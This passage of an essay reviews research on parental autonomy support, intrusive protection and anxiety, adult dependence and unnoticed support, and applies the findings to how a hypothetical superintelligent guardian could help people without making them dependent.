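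Pinquart and Nguyen (2026), in *Cultural Similarities and Differences in the Association of Parental Autonomy Support*, covered 404 studies from 53 countries and distinguished two ways parents support autonomy. Promoting volition means helping children act on their own values and interests, even if they choose to rely on their parents. Promoting independence means getting children to make decisions and solve problems without help.

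Promoting volition correlated at -0.22 with internalizing symptoms, and promoting independence at -0.13. In countries where people accept large differences in power, the link for volition was about as strong as elsewhere, but the link for independence was weaker. Pinquart and Nguyen suggest that children in those countries may take a push towards independence as a sign that their parents don't care. They cite a comparison in which letting teenagers make independent choices went with better outcomes in the United States but not in Ghana.

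If this also holds for adults, a woman who willingly lets a guardian choose her investments keeps the kind of autonomy that seems to matter most for mental health. She would lose it if the guardian chose them against her wishes or made her feel foolish for wanting to choose them herself.

In most of these studies, young people reported how their parents treated them, so the studies measured whether a child felt supported or controlled. None of the comparisons shows that the same act feels the same everywhere. Feeling controlled may be bad for children everywhere, even if what makes them feel controlled differs from place to place.

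A 1999 experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper shows how large these differences can be. They gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose which puzzles to do, some had an experimenter choose for them, and some were told their mothers had chosen. White American children solved the most puzzles when they chose for themselves. Children from Chinese and Japanese American families solved the most when they believed their mothers had chosen. Both groups did worse when the experimenter chose than when they chose for themselves.

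In a second experiment, with a computer game that taught arithmetic, Asian American children did well when their classmates had made some small choices for them, but badly when younger children at another school had made the choices. Who made the choices mattered a great deal, so the children did not simply like having others decide.

A guardian that chose people's puzzles or careers for them might therefore please some and insult others, depending largely on whether they saw it as one of their own or as an outsider. Two neighbours could disagree about that, and a guardian that judged by nationality would often guess wrong. Only about 8% of the variation in Pinquart and Nguyen's analysis was between countries, while most was between studies from the same country.

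### The evidence for each feature

The table rates the evidence that each feature matters in its own right, which is a stricter test than whether the feature is associated with good outcomes.

| Feature | What it predicts | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | More exploration, in babies and in married adults | Moderate. One small experiment separated it from mere presence, but not from the mother's interest in the baby. |
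| Response to a call for help | Secure attachment, even when the response is slow | Good for sensitive care as a whole. Weak for "half the time", which rests on 83 pairs and has no replication. |
| Non-interference | More exploration in couples. Intrusion goes with insecurity in babies and some anxiety in teenagers. | Moderate. Many studies agree, but the links are small and most rely on questionnaires. |
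| Encouragement | Taking on harder challenges. Autonomy support in general goes with greater well-being. | Moderate. Autonomy support has a link of its own, but few studies isolate encouragement. |
| Protection from real hazards | Secure attachment, and possibly better recovery from injury | Weak. Few studies separate it from other care, and experiments would be unethical. |

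## Whether intrusive protection causes anxiety

Children of intrusive parents tend to be slightly more anxious, and there are three main explanations for this. Intrusion may make children anxious, anxious children may prompt their parents to intrude, or parents and children may share genes that make the parents intrusive and the children anxious. These explanations can all be partly true. In Rapee's cycle, for example, a child's fear leads the parents to be protective, and their protection keeps the child fearful.

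If intrusion causes anxiety, a guardian could protect people's confidence by interfering less with everyone. But if fear prompts protectors to intrude, people who were already frightened would be most at risk, and the guardian would have to take special care in responding to them.

### Mothers who followed instructions

Researchers can test whether intrusion causes anxiety by telling some mothers to be intrusive. In *Do controlling maternal behaviours increase state anxiety in children's responses*, De Wilde and Rapee (2008) randomly assigned the mothers of 26 children aged 7 to 13 to either take control or hold back while preparing a practice speech with their child. Each child then had to prepare another speech alone, and those whose mothers had taken control were more anxious.

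However, the instructions also suggested that mothers give their child a sense of how likely the child was to succeed. Creswell, Murray and colleagues (2011), in *Parenting and child anxiety*, pointed out that this makes the result hard to interpret. A child might be nervous because their mother had hinted that they would do badly, whether or not she had also taken over.

Thirlwall and Creswell (2010) tried to avoid this problem in *The impact of maternal control on children's anxious cognitions, behaviours and affect*. They used videos to train 24 mothers of four- and five-year-olds in two styles, so they could compare each child's reactions to both. In the controlling style, the mother gave constant directions and wrote or drew on the child's paper. In the other style, she sat back, went along with the child's ideas and helped only when the child asked. After ten minutes of preparation,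 the child gave a short talk to a camera.

| Average score | Mother held back | Mother took control |
|---|---|---|
| How the child expected to do (1 = a lot better than other children, 5 = a lot worse) | 1.45 | 2.43 |
| Fear just before the talk (1 to 5) | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| Anxious behaviour during the talk | 2.55 | 2.70 |
| How the child thought it had gone (1 = a lot better than other children, 5 = a lot worse) | 1.70 | 1.71 |

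Ten minutes of control made the children less confident and probably more afraid. The table overstates the effect on fear, because the children were already somewhat more afraid before the controlling session (2.14) than before the other one (1.80). Their fear rose by about 0.4 during the controlling session, roughly half the difference in the table.

On average, observers saw little difference in how anxiously the children behaved after their mothers had taken control. Children who were anxious by temperament behaved more anxiously, while calmer children behaved slightly less so. With only 24 families, this pattern barely reached statistical significance.

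The last row of the table shows that, after giving their talks, the children thought they had done equally well whether or not their mothers had been controlling. Thirlwall and Creswell suggest that getting through the talk may have restored the confidence that their mothers' control had taken away. If so, a single episode of intrusion does little harm to a child who still has to complete the task. A father who buys the bread every week instead of letting his child do it takes away that chance to recover.

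Kate Greening, a trainee clinical psychologist, found almost the opposite in *The impact of an Experimental Manipulation of Maternal Involvement on Children's Anxiety* (2011). She gave difficult puzzles to 38 children aged 8 to 11. Each child worked for five minutes while their mother directed them throughout and for five minutes while she kept out of it. The children were less avoidant when directed, averaging 1.42 against 3.11, although Greening had expected them to be more avoidant and anxious. They also reported less anxiety when directed, at 2.29 against 3.32 on a scale from 0 to 10, but this difference just missed the strict significance threshold she had set because she was running several tests.

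Part of the result on avoidance comes from the scoring. Asking for help counted as avoidance, and a child whose mother is already helping has less need to ask. The less intrusive mothers also behaved differently in the two experiments. In Thirlwall and Creswell's experiment, they helped when their children asked. Greening told the mothers in her experiment to respond to such requests by encouraging the child to carry on alone, even though they had the solutions. She was comparing intrusive mothers with mothers who wouldn't help, so it isn't surprising that children preferred the intrusive ones. An intrusive guardian might likewise be less frightening than one that watched people struggle and refused to help.

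Greening also asked how the children felt while their mothers were helping, whereas the other experiments looked at children who were about to face something alone. Help could calm a child while it lasts but leave them less confident afterwards. The directed children felt less in control of the puzzles (2.16 against 2.97 on a scale from 0 to 4). But the children who felt least in control weren't the most anxious, which counts against Chorpita and Barlow's idea that losing control makes children anxious.

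Julia Leonard and colleagues studied persistence, which is closer to exploration than anxiety is. In *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021), they reported that four- and five-year-olds gave up sooner on a new challenge if an adult had just taken over a hard puzzle than if the adult had taught them how to do it. The adult was a researcher, so the effect doesn't require the helper to be the child's parent.

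All these experiments involved only minutes of intrusion, because it would be unethical to assign children to years of it. They show that taking over from a child can lower the child's confidence or persistence soon afterwards, but not whether repeated intrusion leads to anxiety in adulthood.

### Parents who expected trouble

Researchers have also run experiments on what makes parents intrude. Creswell, O'Connor and Brewin (2008), in *The Impact of Parents' Expectations on Parenting Behaviour*, gave 52 children aged 7 to 11 a sheet of 15 anagrams. The first two were easy ("banana" and "monkey"), but no child in a trial run had solved any of the others, which included "sabbatical". The researchers told half the parents that their child would probably enjoy the challenge, and the other half that their child might struggle and become upset.

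The parents who expected distress became slightly more involved, with observers rating their general involvement at 4.19 on a scale from 0 to 8, against 3.69 for the other parents. They also leaned in more, but they did not give significantly more unnecessary help. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted. A standard test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would not have shown a significant effect on involvement.

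Still, the two groups of children were much alike, so the parents were responding to what they had been led to expect. A guardian that predicted distress could likewise step in before anyone was upset. The extra involvement didn't seem to bother these children, who reported no more worry or distress than the others. Several of them said it was "just an experiment".

Jennifer Hudson and two colleagues tested the child's effect on the mother more directly in 2009. They had mothers help other people's children prepare a speech. The mothers got more involved with children who had anxiety disorders than with children who didn't, whether or not their own child was anxious. Since the mothers and children were unrelated, shared genes could not explain the difference.

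In the study by Clarke and colleagues, mothers of anxious children did not report being more protective than other mothers. This result fits less well with the idea that anxious children generally prompt their mothers to protect them. Perhaps a child's fear affects what a mother does in a difficult moment more than how she describes herself on a questionnaire.

### How twins can show that a child evokes control

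Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If mothers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, they are probably responding to traits that the children's genes influence. The mothers' own genes can't explain the difference, because both twins in a pair have the same mother.

Researchers use the size of the difference to estimate how much the children's genes matter. Suppose a mother's control over one twin has a correlation of 0.6 with her control over the other when they are identical, and 0.3 when they are fraternal. The gap of 0.3 comes from the half of their genes that fraternal twins don't share. All of their genes together would account for about twice as much, or 60% of the variation in how controlling mothers are. This percentage is called the "heritability" of maternal control. It measures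 how much children's genes influence the treatment they receive, so it can't show whether mothers inherit a controlling personality.

The method assumes that parents don't treat identical twins alike simply because they look alike. This is reasonable for parents' reactions during a task, but less so for family rules, which parents may deliberately keep the same for both twins.

In *Does childhood anxiety evoke maternal control?* (2010), Thalia Eley and colleagues watched 265 pairs of eight-year-old twins use a drawing toy with their mothers. Children whose mothers were extremely controlling reported more anxiety. Maternal control was 63% heritable and high anxiety 36%. Most of the overlap between control and anxiety came from genes that influenced both, and Eley's team concluded that anxious children had probably prompted their mothers' control.

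The overlap could also have arisen because children evoke control that then harms them. Suppose a boy inherits a tendency to get distracted, so his mother takes over, and her taking over makes him anxious. His genes would then influence both her control and his anxiety, even though her control caused the anxiety.

A more recent study makes this possibility more plausible. In *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology*, Pickett Maravilla, Lyding and colleagues (2026) filmed parents teaching a card game to 632 pairs of twins aged about seven. For every ten seconds of film, observers noted whether the parent had stepped in unasked or restricted the child's independence. This intrusiveness was 51% heritable and was linked to symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), largely through shared genes. Its link with anxiety and depression was too weak for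 the researchers to test for shared genes. Parents may therefore intrude on inattentive children at least as readily as on fearful ones.

The 51% estimate depends heavily on the boys, since parents treated identical girls no more alike than fraternal girls. Parents' reports suggest a much smaller influence. Oliver, Trzaskowski and Plomin (2013), in *Genetics of Parenting*, surveyed more than 2,000 pairs of British twins at each of three ages from 9 to 14, and found that parental control was on average only 13% heritable. The estimates may differ partly because parents describe how they usually behave, whereas observers see them react to a particular child in a tricky situation. Children seem to influence how much their parents control them, but estimates of the size of that influence vary widely.

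### When the parent is anxious too

Eley's later work suggests the opposite, although it concerned anxious parents, not necessarily intrusive ones. *The Intergenerational Transmission of Anxiety* (2015) studied 871 pairs of adult twins in Sweden, each of whom had an adolescent child. A girl shares as many genes with her mother's identical twin as with her mother, but she lives only with her mother. If genes alone explained why anxious mothers have anxious daughters, her anxiety would resemble her aunt's as much as her mother's.

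In the identical-twin families, adolescents' anxiety correlated 0.20 with their own parent's anxiety and 0.11 with that of the parent's twin. Eley's team found significant evidence that living together made parents and children alike in anxiety, but no significant evidence of a genetic effect. But they had little chance of detecting one, because even the cousins in these families share only about a quarter of their genes.

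Living together can also make parents more like their children. *Anxiety in the family*, a study of children adopted at birth, found that children's anxiety at age seven predicted their adoptive mothers' anxiety a year later. The study also found some evidence that anxiety passed from adoptive fathers to their children. Shared genes could not explain either finding.

Parents can pass on fear without overprotecting their children. In an experiment that Creswell and colleagues describe in their review, Friederike Gerull and Ronald Rapee asked mothers to look frightened and disgusted by a toy. Their toddlers then avoided it more than toddlers whose mothers had kept a neutral expression. Clarke and colleagues found that protective mothers tend to be anxious themselves. Anxiety that seems to result from overprotection may therefore be learned from the mothers' expressions instead.

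What parents say about danger can also affect how much threat children see. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers trained the mothers of 30 children to talk through ambiguous situations with them. When mothers favoured harmless explanations and bold plans, their children went on to see less threat, even in situations they hadn't discussed. Threatening explanations did not change children's views. These children were calm, so the results may not apply to anxious children.

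### Following the same families for a year

Most studies compare different families, which may differ in genes, income and much else. Šutić, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Parenting and adolescent anxiety within families*, also compared each family with itself over time. They asked 256 Dutch teenagers and 176 of their parents to fill in questionnaires every two weeks for a year. Genes don't change in two weeks, so they can't easily explain why a teenager is more anxious than usual after a parent has been more intrusive than usual.

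The table shows how strongly intrusion and anxiety are linked, on the same scale as a correlation. The last two rows are predictions, which also account for the teenager's anxiety and the parent's intrusiveness two weeks earlier.

| | Teenagers' reports | Parents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Between families | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Within a family, in the same fortnight | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Anxiety predicting intrusion two weeks later | 0.07 | 0.05 |
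| Intrusion predicting anxiety two weeks later | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Šutić and colleagues found that when teenagers were more anxious than usual, their parents were slightly more intrusive two weeks later. They did not detect a rise in teenagers' anxiety two weeks after parents were more intrusive than usual, and concluded that the teenagers' anxiety was driving the process. Parents also reported giving anxious teenagers less support for their autonomy two weeks later.

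Over two weeks, anxiety and intrusive parenting each appear to have a small effect on the other. There is somewhat better evidence that anxiety comes first, but that conclusion is tentative. In the parents' reports, the two effects are 0.05 and 0.03, and a difference that small could easily be chance. In the teenagers' reports, the effect of anxiety on intrusion was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at teenagers whose parents had also taken part.

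Two weeks may also be the wrong interval. A father who takes over on Monday might make his daughter nervous by Tuesday, or she might become nervous only after he has done it hundreds of times. Šutić and colleagues mention a year-by-year study in which teenagers' social anxiety likewise predicted their parents' later behaviour. In a day-by-day study of psychological control, the direction of influence depended on whether the parent or the teenager was reporting. In the year-long study of preschoolers, by contrast, mothers' reports showed influence in both directions. These findings don't rule out that years of intrusion slowly do harm, which would show up mainly as a difference between families.

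### Teaching parents to protect less

If protection keeps children anxious, teaching parents to protect them less should help. The psychologist Eli Lebowitz and colleagues at Yale tested this with SPACE, a programme in which therapists see only the parents. Parents learn to tell their child that they understand the fear and are confident the child can cope with it. They also gradually stop doing things that help the child avoid what it fears, such as ordering for it in restaurants or sleeping beside its bed.

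In a 2020 trial of 124 children with anxiety disorders, SPACE worked about as well as cognitive behavioural therapy, an established treatment. The children in the SPACE group improved even though therapists worked only with their parents. This is good evidence that parents' responses can help keep a child anxious, but the trial did not test what made the children anxious in the first place.

The Australian programme Cool Little Kids starts earlier, in the preschool years. In 2005 Rapee and colleagues reported a trial of it with 146 children who were unusually wary of new people and situations. Some of their parents attended six group sessions on managing their own worries, protecting their children less and helping them face their fears gradually. A year later, these parents' children were less likely to have anxiety disorders than children whose parents had received no help, though they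 were no less wary by temperament. This fits the idea that temperament comes first and that parents' responses influence whether it turns into a disorder.

For a third trial, reported in *Preventing Onset of Anxiety Disorders in Offspring of Anxious Parents*, Ginsburg, Drake and colleagues (2015) recruited 136 families in which a parent had an anxiety disorder but a child aged 6 to 13 did not. Over the following year, children whose families took part in the programme were less likely to develop an anxiety disorder.

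These trials are the best evidence that parents' behaviour affects children's anxiety over months and years. But each programme taught parents several things at once. A child in the Cool Little Kids trial may have improved because her mother stopped hovering, or because her mother took her to meet a friendly dog every Saturday.

### How a guardian could start the cycle

A few minutes of parental intrusion can make children less confident, and children's fear can make parents more intrusive. Changing how parents respond to fear can also help children who are anxious or likely to become anxious. Nobody has shown that years of intrusion make a calm child anxious.

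A guardian would share no genes with the people it protected, so any part of the link between intrusion and anxiety that comes from shared genes would not apply to it. If it never looked frightened, people also couldn't learn fear from its expression. For both reasons, a guardian might do less harm than an equally intrusive parent.

Protection evoked by a person's own fear is more worrying. Suppose a man becomes nervous about driving after a minor car crash, and the guardian offers to drive him to work. Like the boy at the shop, he misses the practice and grows more afraid, so the guardian offers to drive him everywhere. A guardian that isn't controlling by nature can still start this cycle by responding to fear with more protection.

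The more strongly the protector responds to the man's fear, the further the cycle raises it. Suppose the crash raises his fear by 10 points, and every point of protection he receives adds 0.2 points of fear. If his wife gives him half a point of protection for each point of fear, she responds to the first 10 points with 5 points of protection, which add 1 more point of fear. Each later round adds less, and his fear levels off at about 11. If a guardian gives him 4 points of protection for each point of fear, the first round adds 8 points of fear, the next adds 6.4, and his fear levels off at 50. At 5 points of protection for each point of fear, his fear would never level off.

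These numbers are invented, but they show why effects that are small in families might be larger under a guardian. Each piece of protection does the same harm in all three cases, and only the protector's responsiveness changes. His wife's job and tiredness limit how responsive she can be, but a superintelligence might not have those limits.

Requiring the guardian to wait until people ask for help would not solve this, because frightened people ask for more help. Parents in SPACE learn to turn down some of these requests. They may do that with a nine-year-old, but a guardian that refused to drive a grown man to work in order to improve his character would be treating him as a child, which Kant objected to.

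The guardian could avoid this by following advice like Eley's to parents. In King's College London's *New study sheds light on development of anxiety within families*, she says that protecting an anxious child is natural, but supporting them in taking small risks suited to their age can be more helpful. The guardian could offer to sit beside the man while he drives round the block, and still drive him to work if he prefers. It could also ask him, when he isn't frightened, how he would like it to respond when he is.

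## Whether the pattern holds for adults and for help they do not notice

The man who became nervous about driving is an adult, as most people under a guardian would be, yet nearly all the evidence about intrusion comes from children, teenagers and students. Adults can refuse help, and they already know how to do most of what a protector might take over, so an hour of unneeded help deprives them of less practice than it would a nine-year-old.

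Support seems to matter somewhat differently at different ages. DUPRI's *How Social Support Fuels Human Thriving*, a summary from Duke University, describes a meta-analysis of 604 studies by Jennifer Lansford and colleagues. People who felt supported tended to have better mental health and do better at work, but for health and risky behaviour, support mattered most in childhood and adolescence. The secure-base model, however, predicts that people will go out and try things, which is not the same as feeling supported.

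### Couples who accept each other's dependence

Brooke Feeney, who later studied the features of a secure base with Roxanne Thrush, predicted that adults become more able to manage on their own when their partners accept their need for help. She called this the dependency paradox, since common sense suggests that leaning on a partner makes adults less able to do so. Much as Bowlby had argued about a child and its mother, she reasoned that people who are sure of help can stop worrying about it and get on with other things.

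In *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007), Feeney tested the prediction in two studies of couples. Partners who accepted dependence would, for example, respond sensitively to signs of distress. To measure this acceptance and people's independence, she asked partners about themselves and each other and watched them interact in the laboratory. She also gave people a task to do alone and controlled the help that came from their partners. According to *The Dependency Paradox* (2013), a blog post about her research, the task was a puzzle and the help came by instant message. Finally, she followed couples for six months to see how independently people pursued their goals. Across these methods, people whose partners accepted their dependence relied on those partners less and were more self-sufficient.

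Feeney could decide what help people received during the puzzle, but she couldn't assign anyone an accepting partner. Some partners may be more accepting because they are rarely asked for help. A husband can easily drop everything if his wife needs rescuing twice a year, but he may lose patience if she rings him at work four times a day. Acceptance would then go with independence even if it had done nothing to produce it. A six-month follow-up doesn't remove the problem, because someone who is capable at the start is usually still capable at the end.

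Later research has mostly tested related ideas, with mixed results. *The relationship between attachment and mental health at work*, a narrative review, extends the paradox to working life. In *Partner support and goal outcomes during COVID‐19*, Vowels, Carnelley and Francois‐Walcott (2021) followed 200 adults living with a partner during the first lockdowns. Participants reported daily for a week, and then weekly, how much their partner had encouraged their goals and how those goals were going. People with more encouraging partners did better, but the raw correlations between encouragement and progress, confidence and commitment were only 0.05 to 0.09, so encouragement shared less than 1% of its variation with any of them. Laura Vowels's meta-analysis of other couples had found a moderate link, so lockdown may have been an unusual case. Nearly a third of the goals were also domestic, and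 a partner's encouragement may make little difference to whether someone does the housework.

An ageing parent is more like a guardian than a husband is, at least in having once been far more powerful than the person they support. In *Attachment-Based Support and Depression in Adult Child-Parent Dyads*, Carasso, Segel-Karpas and colleagues (2025) studied 129 pairs of parents and adult children, whose average ages were about 70 and 42. Parents who gave their children a secure base were less depressed, but their children were no less depressed than those of other parents. This is limited evidence, because most people have found other attachment figures by 42 and depression is only loosely related to exploration, but it does not support the idea that adults go on benefiting from a parent's protection as they did in childhood.

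### Thinking about a protector who is somewhere else

The Strange Situation couldn't separate the effect of a mother's presence from the effect of her baby's expectation of help. Adults can think about a protector who is miles away, so researchers can change the thought and keep everything else the same. *Enhancing the “Broaden and Build” Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood* (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2020) reviews experiments that used this method, called security priming.

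In one experiment, Green and Campbell asked people to read sentences about secure or insecure relationships. Those who read the secure sentences were more interested in exploring and liked unfamiliar pictures more. But the insecure sentences may have caused this difference by making the other readers timid. Luke, Sedikides and Carnelley avoided this problem by comparing reminders of security with neutral ones. Their reminders of security made people feel more energetic and more willing to learn, and a better mood did not explain these effects. In a third experiment, people did better on a creative problem after researchers showed them the name of someone they relied on without their noticing it.

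These results give the secure-base model considerable support, because thinking of a protector was enough to produce the effects even though nobody received any help. Mikulincer and Shaver consider the method reliable, although many other priming effects in social psychology have failed to replicate. They also report that the effects disappear once people finish the experiment, and that repeated reminders over several weeks have produced benefits lasting only days. A guardian would be there all the time, but people don't constantly think about things that are always there, just as hardly anyone considers the fire brigade when deciding whether to change careers.

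People can also draw security from objects. In a dissertation on material objects, Keefer (2014) found that a threat reduced people's intentions to explore, but not if he had first reminded them of a possession they valued. This makes it more believable that adults could draw security from a machine that doesn't love them. It is also slightly worrying, because a possession can make people feel secure even though it can't protect them.

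Religious belief is a closer comparison, because many believers count on a protector with unlimited power. The best evidence for Lee Kirkpatrick's view that God serves as an attachment figure comes from people in distress. In experiments with Israeli students, Pehr Granqvist and colleagues found that threatening words brought God to mind more readily, and that the word "God" brought to mind ideas connected with a secure base, at least for some students. These findings show what believers associate with God, but not that they explore more. In 2015, Daniella Kupor and two colleagues reported that reminders of God made people more willing to take risks such as skydiving, apparently because they expected protection. Will Gervais and colleagues repeated the work in two preregistered experiments, published in 2020, and did not find the effect. It is therefore still unclear whether believers use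 God as a base for exploring as well as a refuge.

### Nursing homes

Nursing homes come closer to the life that critics of a guardian have in mind than relationships with a partner or with God do. Partners are roughly equals, and God doesn't do people's daily tasks for them. Nursing home staff mean well, control much of the residents' day and can do nearly everything faster than the residents can.

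From the 1970s, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed American and German nursing homes, recording what a resident did and what the staff did next. The staff paid attention to a resident and kept helping when she let someone else wash or dress her, but mostly ignored her when she washed or dressed herself. Baltes found that carers also rewarded dependence in older people who still lived at home.

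The staff weren't unkind, but they had many people to get to breakfast. A woman who was managing her own buttons didn't seem to need anything, so they left her alone. If she was lonely, she learned each day that struggling with her cardigan would bring her company.

Baltes's explanation differs from Chorpita and Barlow's account, in which children become anxious because they learn that their actions make no difference. The residents she studied had learned that being helpless reliably brought someone to their side, so dependence was a way of keeping some control. She also thought it could be sensible for old people to accept help with dressing and save their strength for something they enjoyed more. On this view, people under a guardian might become dependent without being anxious or unhappy, much as Tocqueville feared.

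Frail residents both need more help and do less for themselves, so observation alone can't show that the staff made anyone dependent. Baltes and two colleagues therefore trained staff to respond to independent behaviour, and reported in 1994 that residents then did more for themselves. At least some of the residents' dependence had come from how staff treated them rather than from their age.

An earlier experiment by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin points the same way. In 1976 they arranged for residents on one floor of a nursing home to hear a talk about how much they could decide for themselves and to be offered a plant to look after. On another floor, residents heard that the staff wanted to make them happy, and nurses watered their plants for them. After three weeks, nurses judged that 93% of the first group had improved, compared with 21% of the second. Each group had only one floor, so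 other differences between the floors could have contributed, and it is hard to attribute so large a change in three weeks entirely to a talk and a plant. The experiment is still relevant because the care on the second floor closely resembles that of a kindly guardian.

In Feeney's couples, people whose partners accepted their dependence were more independent, but in Baltes's nursing homes, staff who responded warmly to dependence produced more of it. In a 2018 review, Feeney and Collins describe a healthy relationship as one where care increases as a person shows more need, and the nursing-home staff did give more care to people who seemed to need it. The main difference was how partners and staff responded when people were coping. A good partner is pleased to hear that a job interview went well, but the staff walked past a woman who had dressed herself. The staff also helped residents with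 things they could do themselves, whereas Feeney's prediction concerned help that people needed.

If a guardian appeared only in emergencies, people who valued its company might learn to get into emergencies to see it. Most adults wouldn't need its company that much, because they get attention from friends, colleagues and children. The danger would be greatest for lonely people and for anyone who came to prefer the guardian's company to other people's.

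### Support that only the giver noticed

The boy at the shop took his father's help to mean that he couldn't manage alone. If some of the harm comes from that message, a protector could avoid that part by helping in ways people don't notice.

Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) studied couples in which one partner was preparing for the bar exam, the test US law graduates take before they can practise. The examinees kept diaries of the support they received, and their partners kept diaries of the support they gave. Many acts of support appeared only in the giver's diary. The examinees were less depressed and anxious when their partners had given support that they didn't report receiving than when they knew about it.

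In three experiments published in 2007, Niall Bolger and David Amarel decided who received which help, which ruled out the possibility that partners simply help more openly on bad days. Students expecting to give a stressful speech met a woman who seemed to be another student but worked for the researchers. She supported them either openly or in a way that didn't look like support. Support worked when it didn't imply that the students couldn't cope. The disguised support left them less upset than open support or none, while open support either did nothing or made matters worse.

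In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) suspected that the quality of help mattered more than whether people saw it. They asked 67 couples to fill in a short questionnaire every night for two weeks. Anyone who had told their partner about a problem, such as trouble at work, rated how much the partner had made them feel understood, valued and cared for. The partner rated how hard they had tried to do this. Maisel and Gable called support responsive if it scored at or above the average.

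The table compares days when only one partner reported support with days when neither mentioned discussing a problem. All the measures run from 1 to 5.

| Support that day | Change in sadness | Change in anxiety | Change in feeling connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed and responsive | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Noticed but unresponsive | 0.28 | 0.32 | -0.48 |
| Unnoticed and responsive | -0.01 | -0.01 | 0.06 |
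| Unnoticed and unresponsive | 0.14 | 0.13 | -0.23 |

Unresponsive help went with a worse day whether or not the recipient noticed it. Responsive help that people noticed brought couples closer, but it still went with slightly more anxiety. When responsive help went unnoticed, people's mood was about the same as on a day without help. That may still be a good result, because probably nothing had gone wrong on most of the days without help.

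Maisel and Gable counted support as unnoticed on days when a partner reported responding to a problem that the recipient didn't report mentioning. But people forget small worries by bedtime more easily than large ones, so some of these may just have been days with smaller worries. Bolger and Amarel's experiments don't have this weakness, but they lasted only minutes and the helper was a stranger.

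Responsiveness may not be enough either. *Regulatory Effectiveness of Social Support* combined eight studies and found that support helped people manage themselves more when it met their needs in managing the situation. Meeting those needs predicted the benefits better than how responsive the support seemed. People who received more of this support before a stressful speech were more motivated to do well, and those who were more motivated gave better speeches. A guardian that was only kind to a frightened speaker might comfort her without helping her prepare.

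### When people need to see the help

Some people need to see that they are being helped. Girme and colleagues (2013) filmed 61 couples in New Zealand while each partner spent five minutes discussing something they wanted to change about themselves. Observers rated how much visible and invisible support the other partner gave. Visible support included open reassurance and affection. Invisible support was less direct, such as joking about something else or describing how a friend had got through a similar difficulty.

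Afterwards, people rated how upset they had been and how far the discussion had helped them towards their goal. Each extra point of visible support (on a scale from 1 to 7) went with a helpfulness rating 0.32 points higher among people who were relatively distressed, but 0.28 points lower among those who were calm. The distressed people scored only around 4 out of 7 for distress, so people didn't have to be in crisis to welcome reassurance.

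Invisible support made no difference to how people rated the discussion. But when Girme and colleagues telephoned every three months for the next year, people who had received more invisible support reported more progress, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of support. Visible support had no detectable effect on progress. Neither the couples' happiness with their relationships nor how often they kept discussing the goal explained the result. Nobody told the partners how to behave, however, so the kind of support people received may have depended on how well they were already doing. For example, a man who is doing well at giving up smoking may get a relaxed conversation about his cousin's attempt, while one who has failed five times gets a pep talk.

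The benefits of unnoticed help can also take time to appear. In *Does support need to be seen?* (2018), people whose partners had given unnoticed help were more satisfied with their relationship the next day. They were also more satisfied with things like their partner's share of the household chores, so they may have been responding to a partner who was generally considerate that week.

Visible emotional support may be least useful to the people who want it most. In *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals*, people who strongly believed they needed others' approval and care felt worse and less supported after emotional support from a partner. Perfectionists did not react this way. If this holds under a guardian, it would be a mistake to give the most dependent people increasing reassurance, even though they would probably be the ones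 asking for it.

### A known protector whose help goes unnoticed

Every examinee in Bolger's diaries knew that they had a partner, and usually knew that the partner was on their side. They failed to notice particular acts of help, such as the partner doing the washing-up before they came to bed. The diaries therefore don't show that the best guardian is one nobody has heard of, like Tegmark's hidden god.

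People have to know they have a secure base, but they don't have to notice each act of help. Shrout (2009) describes the hypothesis that a pattern of support over time leads people to believe their partner will be there for them, and that this belief benefits them even when no support is evident. The results from the New Zealand couples fit this well. People made more progress over the following year if they felt more supported after the discussion or had received more invisible support, and each link held when Girme and colleagues controlled for the other. A known protector that mostly helped unobtrusively could provide both benefits.

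The speakers in Bolger and Amarel's experiments had no such relationship with their helper, but the disguised support still calmed them. So a hidden protector could help people somewhat at the time, though it couldn't be a secure base.

"Unnoticed" also covers two different situations. The New Zealanders heard the story about the friend but didn't think of it as help. If a guardian had repaired a fault in the brakes of their bus, they wouldn't have known that anything had happened. There is a lot of research on disguised encouragement and almost none on prevented accidents, which would be most of what a guardian did. At least people can't feel incompetent because of an accident they don't know was prevented. Disguised encouragement might be harder to accept from a superintelligence than from a wife, because once people knew that it chose its anecdotes to improve their morale, they might question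 everything else it told them.

Unnoticed help might also make it easier to live with a protector that nobody can repay. *Examining the Role of Emotional Support Equity in Marital Relationships* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies which found that receiving emotional support can worsen people's mood, and that this effect is weaker when they support their partner in return. In Carasso's families, too, the people who gave a secure base had less depression. A passenger who never learns about the brakes can't feel indebted for them in particular, though she may still feel she owes the guardian a great deal. She would be better off if other people needed something from her.

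## Whether a superintelligence could be available without intruding

A guardian that repairs a bus's brakes takes no task away from the passengers, who were never going to check them. Most help is less clear-cut. If the guardian corrects a mistake in a woman's accounts, it spares her a loss, but she may never learn that she tends to make that mistake. A protector that wants people to stay capable has to decide how much of each mistake to leave uncorrected. Parents face the same decision, and two economists have worked out what an ideal parent would do.

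### How much of a mistake to let through

*Parental Guidance and Supervised Learning* (Lizzeri and Siniscalchi, 2007) models a child who repeatedly performs a task, each time making its best guess at the right way to do it. The right way varies a little around a fixed average, which the parent knows and the child has to learn. The child's loss is the square of the gap between its guess and the right answer, so a mistake twice as large produces four times the loss.

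The parent can step in to narrow the gap, but the child sees only the combined result and can't tell how much of it came from its own choice. If the parent quietly makes everything turn out well, the child will conclude that its choices were right.

Lizzeri and Siniscalchi compare three simple policies. A parent who lets go never interferes. A parent who shelters fully corrects the child's whole average mistake, which minimizes the immediate loss but teaches the child nothing. A parent who runs a boot camp makes mistakes hurt more than they naturally would, so the child learns faster. Lizzeri and Siniscalchi prove that the best policy is partial sheltering, in which the parent corrects some of the mistake and lets the child feel the rest. The parent should correct less if the child will have to manage alone for longer later.

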